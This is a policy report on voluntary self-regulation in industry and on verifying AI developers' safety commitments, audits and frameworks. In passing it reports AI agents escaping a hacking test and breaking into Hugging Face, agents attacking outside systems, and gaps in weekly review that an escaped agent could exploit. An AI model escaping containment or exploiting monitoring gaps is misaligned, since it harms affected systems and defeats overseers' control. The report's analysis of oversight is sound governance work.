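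From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

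The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. According to an early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), they certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require it to meet any level of emissions. That can't be the whole explanation, because certification to the international standard ISO 14001 also covers management systems, and the two most systematic studies of it found that certified plants cut pollution more than others did. Those plants had chosen to be certified, though, whereas Responsible Care's members were required to be. The programme also had less left to add, because by 2002 laws covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

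American nuclear power companies set up a stricter arrangement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them. Rees based his judgement on a detailed case study, without a comparison group like King and Lenox's.

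### Pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and in return they got certificates, favourable publicity and technical information. They had no individual targets and faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

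Much of that fall might have happened without the programme. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that an international treaty was already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86% during the programme, compared with 40% for the other 15. Congress had also listed the chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies expected binding limits later. Since 1989 the public could see how much each plant released. Because the EPA measured reductions from 1988, a company could join in 1991 and take credit for cuts it had already made.

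Even identifying the participants is difficult, because the EPA counted a company as a participant if just one of its plants joined. In Bi and Khanna's data, 1,268 participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had joined. A study that counted every plant of a participating company would therefore include more than four non-participating plants for each plant that had joined.

Studies of individual plants also disagree. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the EPA's 33/50 program, and found no link between whether a plant had made its own commitment and how much its releases fell. But in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) found that participating plants cut releases significantly faster than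 non-participants.

The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the difference. Vidovic and Khanna's approach removes differences between companies that join and companies that don't, but a parent company that promised a cut may have made it at plants that never signed up. Bi and Khanna also used plants whose owners didn't join, which avoids that problem but again leaves the possibility that greener companies both join programmes and pollute less.

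The programme does seem to have changed how plants dealt with waste. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) found that, in a sample of about 12,000 plants, participation made a plant 9% to 35% more likely to adopt a given type of measure, such as recycling a chemical or using less of it. The largest effect was on treating waste after producing it, the EPA's least preferred approach. After the programme ended in 1995, participants kept up their extra recycling and treatment but not their extra efforts to produce less waste.

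In metal finishing, which involves plating and coating metal parts, it is easier to separate the effect of a voluntary programme from that of a threatened rule. The EPA proposed wastewater limits for the industry in 1995 and tougher ones in 2001. Between those dates it launched a voluntary programme with seven numerical goals, including a 90% cut in releases of organic chemicals, and an independent centre to track members' progress. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) covered 199 plants, 65 of them members. It found that membership brought little or no extra reduction over the whole period, although members made more progress than non-members in the later years. The threat of regulation was associated with significant cuts by both groups. In 2003 the EPA exempted the industry after calculating that the rule would close half of its small contract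 shops.

### Medicine

Doctors have less reason than polluters to resist good advice, since following it seldom loses them customers, but they are still slow to change. Researchers often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach patients. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, went back to the 2000 paper behind that number and found a more complicated result. Across nine areas of medicine, it took an average of 15.6 years from a landmark study until doctors used the finding half the time. The finding took 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, and doctors took another 9.3 to act on it. Adoption may be faster now. However, *A randomized matched-pairs study of feasibility, acceptability, and effectiveness of systems consultation* reports that only about 55% of American adults receive the recommended care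 for 30 common conditions, a share that has hardly changed since 2003.

Sending doctors the guidance again does little. In January 2005, researchers in Ontario randomly assigned 4,231 family practices to four groups. They mailed one group a postcard-sized reminder to prescribe more heart medicine to diabetic patients, another a two-page article, a third both, and the last neither. *Printed educational materials directed at Ontario family physicians do not improve adherence* (Howie, Klar and colleagues, 2021) reports that a year later, doctors had stepped up treatment for about 46% of patients in each group. The trial included 185,000 patients, so it would probably have detected even a small effect. Other trials have found that printed advice helps more, and *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* cites reviews that put the improvement at between 2 and 8 percentage points.

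Measuring what doctors do and showing them the results works somewhat better. *Audit and feedback* (2026), the current review of this method by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, covers 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. The median gain in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points. Giving larger trials more weight produces an estimated average gain of 6.2 points, with a plausible range of 4.1 to 8.2. If 55 of every 100 patients were getting the right treatment, about 61 would get it after an audit. Many of the trials added training or reminders, so the gain can't all be attributed to measurement and feedback.

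Feedback led to larger gains when doctors saw their own figures instead of their team's, compared themselves with the best performers instead of the average, and received a specific plan for improvement. An agency could do all of this for frontier AI, because it would have only a handful of companies to assess. The effect may not be the same size, though. Medical guidelines are meant to change thousands of small decisions that busy people make from habit. Restricting access to a model's weights can be a single decision by a few executives, who may have commercial reasons to refuse.

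### Cybersecurity

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework, one of its best-known documents, in 2014 for companies that run power grids, banks, water systems and other essential services. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tried several times to find out who uses it. In February 2022 GAO reported that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 sectors, had taken first steps in four more, and had not started in the other nine. Organisations that GAO interviewed for a 2020 report described some improvements in their security, but the agencies had no figures for whole sectors. Eight years after the framework was published, the government did not know how many of the intended users followed it or whether those that did suffered fewer attacks.

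Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, also from 2014, is narrower and easier to check. It sets out five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and organisations can earn a certificate by completing an assessment. A higher level adds a hands-on technical test. The government requires a certificate for some of its contracts, but the scheme is otherwise voluntary, unlike the government's code for connected devices, which became law. In a 2025 government survey, only about 3% of British businesses said they followed the scheme.

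Most of the evidence that the certification scheme works comes from people close to it. The government, which owns the scheme, says that organisations with the protections in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. But businesses choose whether to get certified, and those that do are probably more careful in other ways too, so the protections may not account for the whole difference. Researchers at Lancaster University, who did not sell certificates, tested the protections against 200 known weaknesses on small companies' networks and found that the protections wholly or partly dealt with nearly all of them. That result applies only to properly installed protections, and a certificate based on a company's own answers doesn't guarantee proper installation.

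### Biology

In 1974 leading American biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, NIH published guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by estimated danger and specified the type of laboratory for each class, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility with airlocks. They also prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for the most powerful toxins.

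The guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money, but few academic biologists could work without it, so the rules covered most university laboratories without a statute. Each university had to set up a committee to review planned experiments, and NIH itself reviewed the riskiest. Colleagues therefore did much of the checking, and it sometimes failed. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe enough, and later destroyed the material. But researchers who broke the rules could lose grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

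Private firms did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the guidelines to them, but passed none. Many companies said they would comply anyway, and from 1980 NIH let them submit their plans for review and protected their trade secrets. They had reasons to cooperate. Congress might have revived the bills, the companies wanted to hire university scientists, and some towns, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory within their limits. But NIH had no power to inspect companies, so nobody knows how fully they complied.

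NIH also paid for experiments to find out whether the danger was real. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Results like this helped persuade NIH to relax the guidelines in stages from the end of 1978. Research funding and guidance thus worked together much as in Frazier's proposed research-regulation cycle. The findings also make it hard to judge how much the guidelines helped. The guidelines clearly changed how biologists worked, and no known outbreak followed, but there might have been none without them.

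### The conditions for success and frontier AI

Voluntary programmes did better when they had specific targets, an outside check, a credible threat of a worse alternative, and participants with something to lose. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, also stresses outside pressure and impartial evaluation. It adds that successful programmes give members a forum for revising the rules.

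| Programme | Specific targets | Outside check | Threat | What participants could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | No | General fear of regulation | The industry's reputation | No faster fall in pollution, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | No | Management systems only | Weaker, as laws already covered most of it | Membership, in theory | No detectable change |
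| 33/50 | For the country, not each company | Public emissions data | Expected air rules | Good publicity | Disputed |
| Metal finishing | Yes | Independent tracking | A proposed rule | The cost of that rule | Cuts went with the threat more than with membership |
| Nuclear inspections | Plant standards | Industry institute and regulator | Shutdown | Income from the plant | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgement |
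| NIH guidelines | Yes | University committees and NIH | Bills in Congress | Federal grants | Changed laboratory practice, with unknown effect on harm |

Half a dozen programmes are too few to show how much each condition contributes. Metal finishers had precise goals and independent tracking, but membership still added little at first, so those two conditions are evidently not enough without some form of pressure. The nuclear and biological programmes met all four conditions, but their results were measured least well.

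Frontier developers have no grants to lose, but a disaster at one would probably damage the others, as Bhopal did in the chemical industry. Because there are so few of them, each would bear a large share of the damage, which gives each a reason to take precautions and to press its rivals to do the same. King and Lenox also point out that in small groups, one or two members may value a shared benefit enough to do more than their share to provide it. But nuclear power companies could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other, which AI developers can't count on.

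AI developers in the United States face a real but vague threat of regulation. The US government has already restricted Anthropic's models once, and California is suing OpenAI. But developers have no draft rule that shows what would be good enough to avoid regulation, whereas metal finishers could read the proposed limits and work out what it would cost to meet them. Specific targets are even scarcer. NIST's draft on misuse sets no deadlines, and companies set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks, much as Responsible Care members chose their own goals.

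Outside checks on AI developers are only partial. The American and British institutes test models with the developers' permission, but testing what a model can do won't show how many employees can copy its weights. AI also has no equivalent of the emissions data that made the chemical studies possible. King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care's members were no better than other companies only because the law made every large plant report its releases, whether or not its owner had joined. Without common reporting, voluntary guidance on AI could fail for years without anyone being able to prove it. This strengthens the case for the disclosure duties that Casper and colleagues want, even for a government that prefers to keep the precautions themselves voluntary.

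## Checking whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments

An outsider checking whether an AI company kept a promise usually has to start with what the company has chosen to publish.

The checker first rewrites the promise as yes-or-no questions, called indicators. They then answer each question from public evidence and publish the answers with reasons so that the company can dispute them. Writing the questions is the hard part. In 2023, for example, AI companies promised the White House that they would protect unreleased model weights. "Protect" is too vague to score, but the text also named three measures: storing the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to people who need it for their jobs. Two people who read the same company documents have a reasonable chance of agreeing on whether the documents describe each measure.

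### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not cancel the commitments.

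In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the conduct of all 16 companies up to 31 December 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They accepted only what companies had deliberately published about themselves, which excluded leaks and newspaper investigations.

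| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

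The average company scored 53% overall. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. On model weight security, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

The study gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies that scored zero but a chart credits with all three measures. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

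The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, since about half the answers were yes, but many scores still depended on judgement. Wang and colleagues blame vague commitments for much of the disagreement. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children", for instance, without saying how. When a company's conduct was contradictory, the researchers gave it credit for the helpful part. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

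### Not done or not disclosed

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any other commitment does not prove that a company broke its promise.

The difference could be large. Suppose companies that don't take a precaution never claim to, and half of those that do publish evidence of it. An average score of 17% would then mean that about a third of the precautions were in place. If only one in five published evidence, the figure would be about 83%. The study's scores can't be used to tell these cases apart because nobody knows how often companies take precautions without publishing evidence.

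Companies can reasonably withhold some details of their security, since publishing them could help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security by publishing something, apparently without revealing much sensitive information. A company can say that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme catches people. Companies that promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws have less excuse for silence, because a reward works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

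A clearer scoring system would use three answers: "shown", "contradicted" and "no evidence". "Contradicted" would require proof, such as a court finding or an admission, and "no evidence" would serve as a request for the company to respond. The percentage would be harder to calculate, but readers could see which companies had broken a promise and which had only failed to document keeping it.

Some of the high scores are also misleading. The 92% average for marking AI-generated content includes companies that got the points automatically because they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84%. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks.

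The total also depends on how many indicators each commitment happens to have. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and the security of model weights for only three, so a company could leave its weights unprotected and still score 90%. The weight security score is therefore more useful than the total for judging the risk of theft.

### Whether the commitments changed anything

Even a perfect score would not show that a company had acted because of its promise, since Wang and colleagues did not score the signatories' conduct before July 2023 or the conduct of companies that never signed. For example, every signatory reported what its models could do, but a company with a product to sell would do that anyway.

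The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' existing business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. The forum may have helped its members comply, or companies that already took these precautions may have been more likely to join.

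A researcher could better judge whether the commitments had an effect by applying the 30 indicators to what each company had published by June 2023, and to developers that never signed, such as Mistral. The commitments probably contributed if signatories improved much more than the others, but customers or competition would be a more likely explanation if everyone improved equally.

The scores also don't measure whether a precaution works. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, yet in July 2026 its agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face. The test was a form of red-teaming, so OpenAI was keeping its commitment but carrying it out badly.

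Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. A commitment should state precisely its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. It should be targeted, because it makes little sense to ask a company that trains no models to guard its model weights. It should also enable public verification, for instance by requiring each company to report after six months what it did about each commitment and which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise. They cite Anthropic's web page listing its commitments and what it has done about each as a partial example.

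### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Their most important commitment was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was easier to check than anything in the White House document. Each company also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

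A typical framework works like a series of if-then statements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes developers committing in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. For example, a developer might promise that if its tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will add stronger safeguards before releasing the model and better security against theft of the weights.

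Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, but published frameworks can be weak. In late 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any framework quantified the risk the company would accept or specified clearly when it would stop development. Ten of the 12 companies were original Seoul signatories, and the other six signatories were not scored.

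SaferAI's scores aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because SaferAI rated companies' written frameworks, while Wang and colleagues rated what companies did. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or write a thin one and still act carefully. SaferAI also used a more demanding standard than the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promises.

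The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades companies more broadly. It collects evidence on their policies and conduct and asks a panel of experts to grade them on it. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparing for the loss of control over very capable AI. Expert grades can reflect things that a yes-or-no question misses, such as a company meeting every indicator half-heartedly. They are also harder to dispute, because a company can't easily prove that an expert was too severe, whereas it can challenge a "no" by producing the missing document.

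Checking is harder still where companies disclose less. Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to assess models before release and test them throughout their use. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but didn't publish the results. Unpublished tests like these would score zero under the method used to assess the White House commitments.

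### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

A company can also change a commitment before keeping it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if it didn't yet have the safeguards they required. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

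Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while its rivals continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might not manage the strictest safeguards without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

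The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals, and to grade its own progress towards those goals. It might still delay a model if it believed both that it was ahead of other AI developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

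Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks, welcomed the public reports. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause is useful mainly because it binds a company when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when competition had made stopping very expensive.

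Anthropic's argument about rivals is still serious. A unilateral pause protects the public only if other developers are well behind or decide to stop too, and by 2026 neither looked likely. Withdrawing the promise openly was also more honest than keeping it on the website and finding an excuse later. But Anthropic could have raised the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. If competition is a good enough reason to abandon a unilateral commitment, nobody should rely on any unilateral commitment that would make a company fall behind its rivals.

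Other frameworks let companies relax their commitments under certain conditions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Readers at least know in advance when the commitment may weaken. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but developers can still rewrite them.

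A scorer who compares a company only with its current framework will miss all of this. A developer that lowers a threshold's requirements in March, then meets only those lower requirements when it crosses the threshold in April, has fully complied with the new text. The scorer therefore needs to keep every version, record what each revision weakened or strengthened, and compare the company's conduct with the promise in force when it made its decision. They should also check for older promises that a revision leaves in place. For example, Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, and it is unclear how its new policy fits with that promise.

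### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

Six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had attacked outside systems. The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

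Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems.
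2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord has no penalties. Trump suggested that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law on deceptive claims.

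Supporters don't present the accord as a finished system. Zuckerberg called it "a start". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles that "sets forth expectations". Johnson also said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, which is an argument for promises that companies can update quickly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a route to a self-regulation standard and calls it "in many ways a positive step", but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

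Trump argued that the companies have too much to lose, and told reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other." The companies do have a reason to care about one another's safety, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. But the four layers give Google no right to inspect OpenAI, or even to see its auditor's report, and companies can't police each other without that kind of access.

Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. The accord may therefore have changed less than its text suggests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much when the harm from each incident could grow as models improve. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university, was more favourable and thought that leaving companies room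 to innovate could also produce better safety methods.

The layer that puts an internal team in charge of the controls addresses a weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. An internal team with real authority might have made those concerns harder to ignore. But the accord leaves each company to settle the details that determine a team's authority, such as whether the team can stop a test without asking the executives who want the results.

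### The December timetable

The accord originally had no deadlines. In October the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. An outsider could check some of them much more easily than others.

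| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company says about the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company has published one, and what it contains |
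| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the company says the meeting took place |

These are better indicators than most of the 2023 commitments provided, because each has a deadline and a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by then. A researcher could use the table to check six companies and publish the 30 answers in February 2027.

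The deadlines are loose. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tries to arrange a meeting and fails has kept that promise. The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report two years later, after releasing several more models.

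The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because auditors are due a month before the minimum standards that they would presumably check. Hiring auditors early could help if they point out standards that nobody could test, but an auditor who helps write a company's standards will later be partly judging their own work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the December announcement did not define the "critical areas" that the controls should cover, though the September text gives examples.

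### Who audits the auditors

The 2023 commitments had a similar weakness. When companies signed them, the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that some called for third-party oversight without specifying who would carry it out. The 2026 accord makes outside assessment one of its four layers but still doesn't specify who is qualified to do it.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from auditors. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, calls the lack of rules a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors (*Schellman CEO*, Fortune, 2026). *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also written by an auditor, calls for rules for the same reason and argues that they would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors have a commercial interest, since established firms would gain from rules that kept out cheaper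 rivals. Their argument is still sound, because developers will choose and pay their own auditors.

American law deals with this problem for company accounts. Listed companies also have internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. But after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that created a public body to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The law also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The accord has adopted most of this structure, but it has no public inspector and does not bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

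The audit's wording is also a weakness, because an auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends to review its agents' activity once a week, an auditor could confirm that it does so every Monday, even though an agent that escaped on Tuesday would have six days before anyone looked. The chemical industry's certificates had much the same weakness.

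An audit may do some good even if it isn't published. A director who has read a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later, and a court might order the company to hand over the report, so the board has a reason to fix serious problems. But the company's lawyers also have a reason to prefer an auditor who writes vaguely, so the benefit depends on rules about what a report must contain.

### The accord against the 2025 recommendations

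Of the three recommendations by Wang and colleagues, the accord best follows the one on targeting. It covers six companies instead of 16 and concerns the training and use of frontier models, so it doesn't commit companies to protecting models when they don't build any. However, it commits Nvidia, which earns most of its money from chips, to the same four steps as Anthropic. A commitment written for Nvidia might also have covered what it knows about customers who buy large numbers of chips.

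The accord is only partly precise. It calls for "robust" controls, but reasonable people could disagree about whether almost any control is robust. It names several kinds of danger, but no test, threshold or response time. The December dates make the timing of some actions precise but don't clarify their content. A company can prove that it hired an auditor, but nobody has said what evidence would show that its models are under control.

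It is weakest on public verification. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the roadmap is the only item on the December timetable that must be made public. Three weeks before the signing, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had made the same complaint about the government's unpublished testing framework.

The companies could solve many of these problems without changing the accord. Each could name its auditor, publish the standards the auditor will use, and release a summary of every audit report, listing which controls failed and when the company will fix them. The summaries could leave out secret details about attacks. A company that did this could also show worried customers evidence of its work, which would give it an advantage over a rival that had done the same work but published nothing.

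## Deciding when guidance should become law

A government that starts with voluntary guidance must eventually decide whether the guidance is working. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a general method in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, in which the regulator begins with persuasion, moves to penalties if a company doesn't cooperate, and returns to persuasion once it does. The regulator should rarely need the harsher penalties as long as all companies believe it would use them.

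### Persuasion with a threat behind it

Braithwaite's 1989 paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* explains the theory in terms of businesses' mixed motives. Most companies obey most laws because they are laws, but some obey only when it is profitable. Companies that care only about profit will exploit a regulator that relies entirely on persuasion. But a regulator that relies mostly on punishment loses the goodwill of the other companies, and its inspectors spend more time in court than on inspections. Braithwaite thought regulators should rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in frontier AI.

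Braithwaite arranged sanctions in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the bottom, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally loss of the company's licence. A second pyramid applies to a whole industry and runs from self-regulation up to detailed commands with automatic punishment.

The middle levels matter because companies may not believe in a drastic threat. Braithwaite gives the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a station off the air, which is politically impossible except in extreme cases. Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $2 million. A ban on its model would cost it $200 million, but the developer sees only a 0.5% chance of one. The expected cost of the ban is $1 million, so the developer skips the precaution. A $5 million fine that the regulator would impose half the time has an expected cost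 of $2.5 million, so the developer would take the precaution to avoid it.

The US government had much the same problem in 2026. It could publicly criticise a developer, as it did with Meta, or use export controls to stop a model's distribution, as it did with Anthropic. It had few sanctions in between, and it had not said what conduct would lead it to use export controls.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Among 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, though the data could not show whether these agencies got better results than the others. Regulators have also found gradual escalation hard to carry out. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary, adds that a third party must be involved, or industry money will capture the regulator. A consumer group could fill that role, but it would struggle to do so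 for a testing framework it isn't allowed to read.

### Britain's code for connected devices

In October 2016 attackers took over about 100,000 cameras, routers and other household devices by trying common passwords such as "admin". They used the devices to knock Twitter, Netflix and PayPal offline. Two years later Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a voluntary code for companies that make such products. DCMS's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) contains 13 guidelines and gives priority to three:

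1. Don't ship devices with a universal default password.
2. Give people who discover a security flaw a public way to report it, and act on their reports.
3. Keep the software updated, and publish the minimum period for which updates will continue.

*Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), DCMS's assessment of the case for a law, later brought together several measures of uptake.

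| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers that had publicly pledged to follow the code | 3 |
| Manufacturers worldwide with a policy for receiving reports of flaws | 10% in 2018, 13% in 2019, 19% in 2020 |
| Products with a default password, out of 253 tested | 9.9% |
| Products with clear information on how long updates would last, out of the same 253 | 1.6% |

About nine in ten products had no default password, but almost no company told customers how long updates would last. There is no matching password figure from before the code to show whether it helped.

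Ministers decided to regulate before most of the figures existed. On 1 May 2019, less than seven months after the code appeared, the minister Margot James announced a consultation on regulation. She said in *Margot James speech at the IET Conference* that it was "now clear that decisive action is needed". A manufacturer that began redesigning a product when the code came out might not have had it on sale by then, so the voluntary approach had hardly been given a fair trial. But the later figures supported the decision, since the share of manufacturers with a reporting policy rose by less than five percentage points a year.

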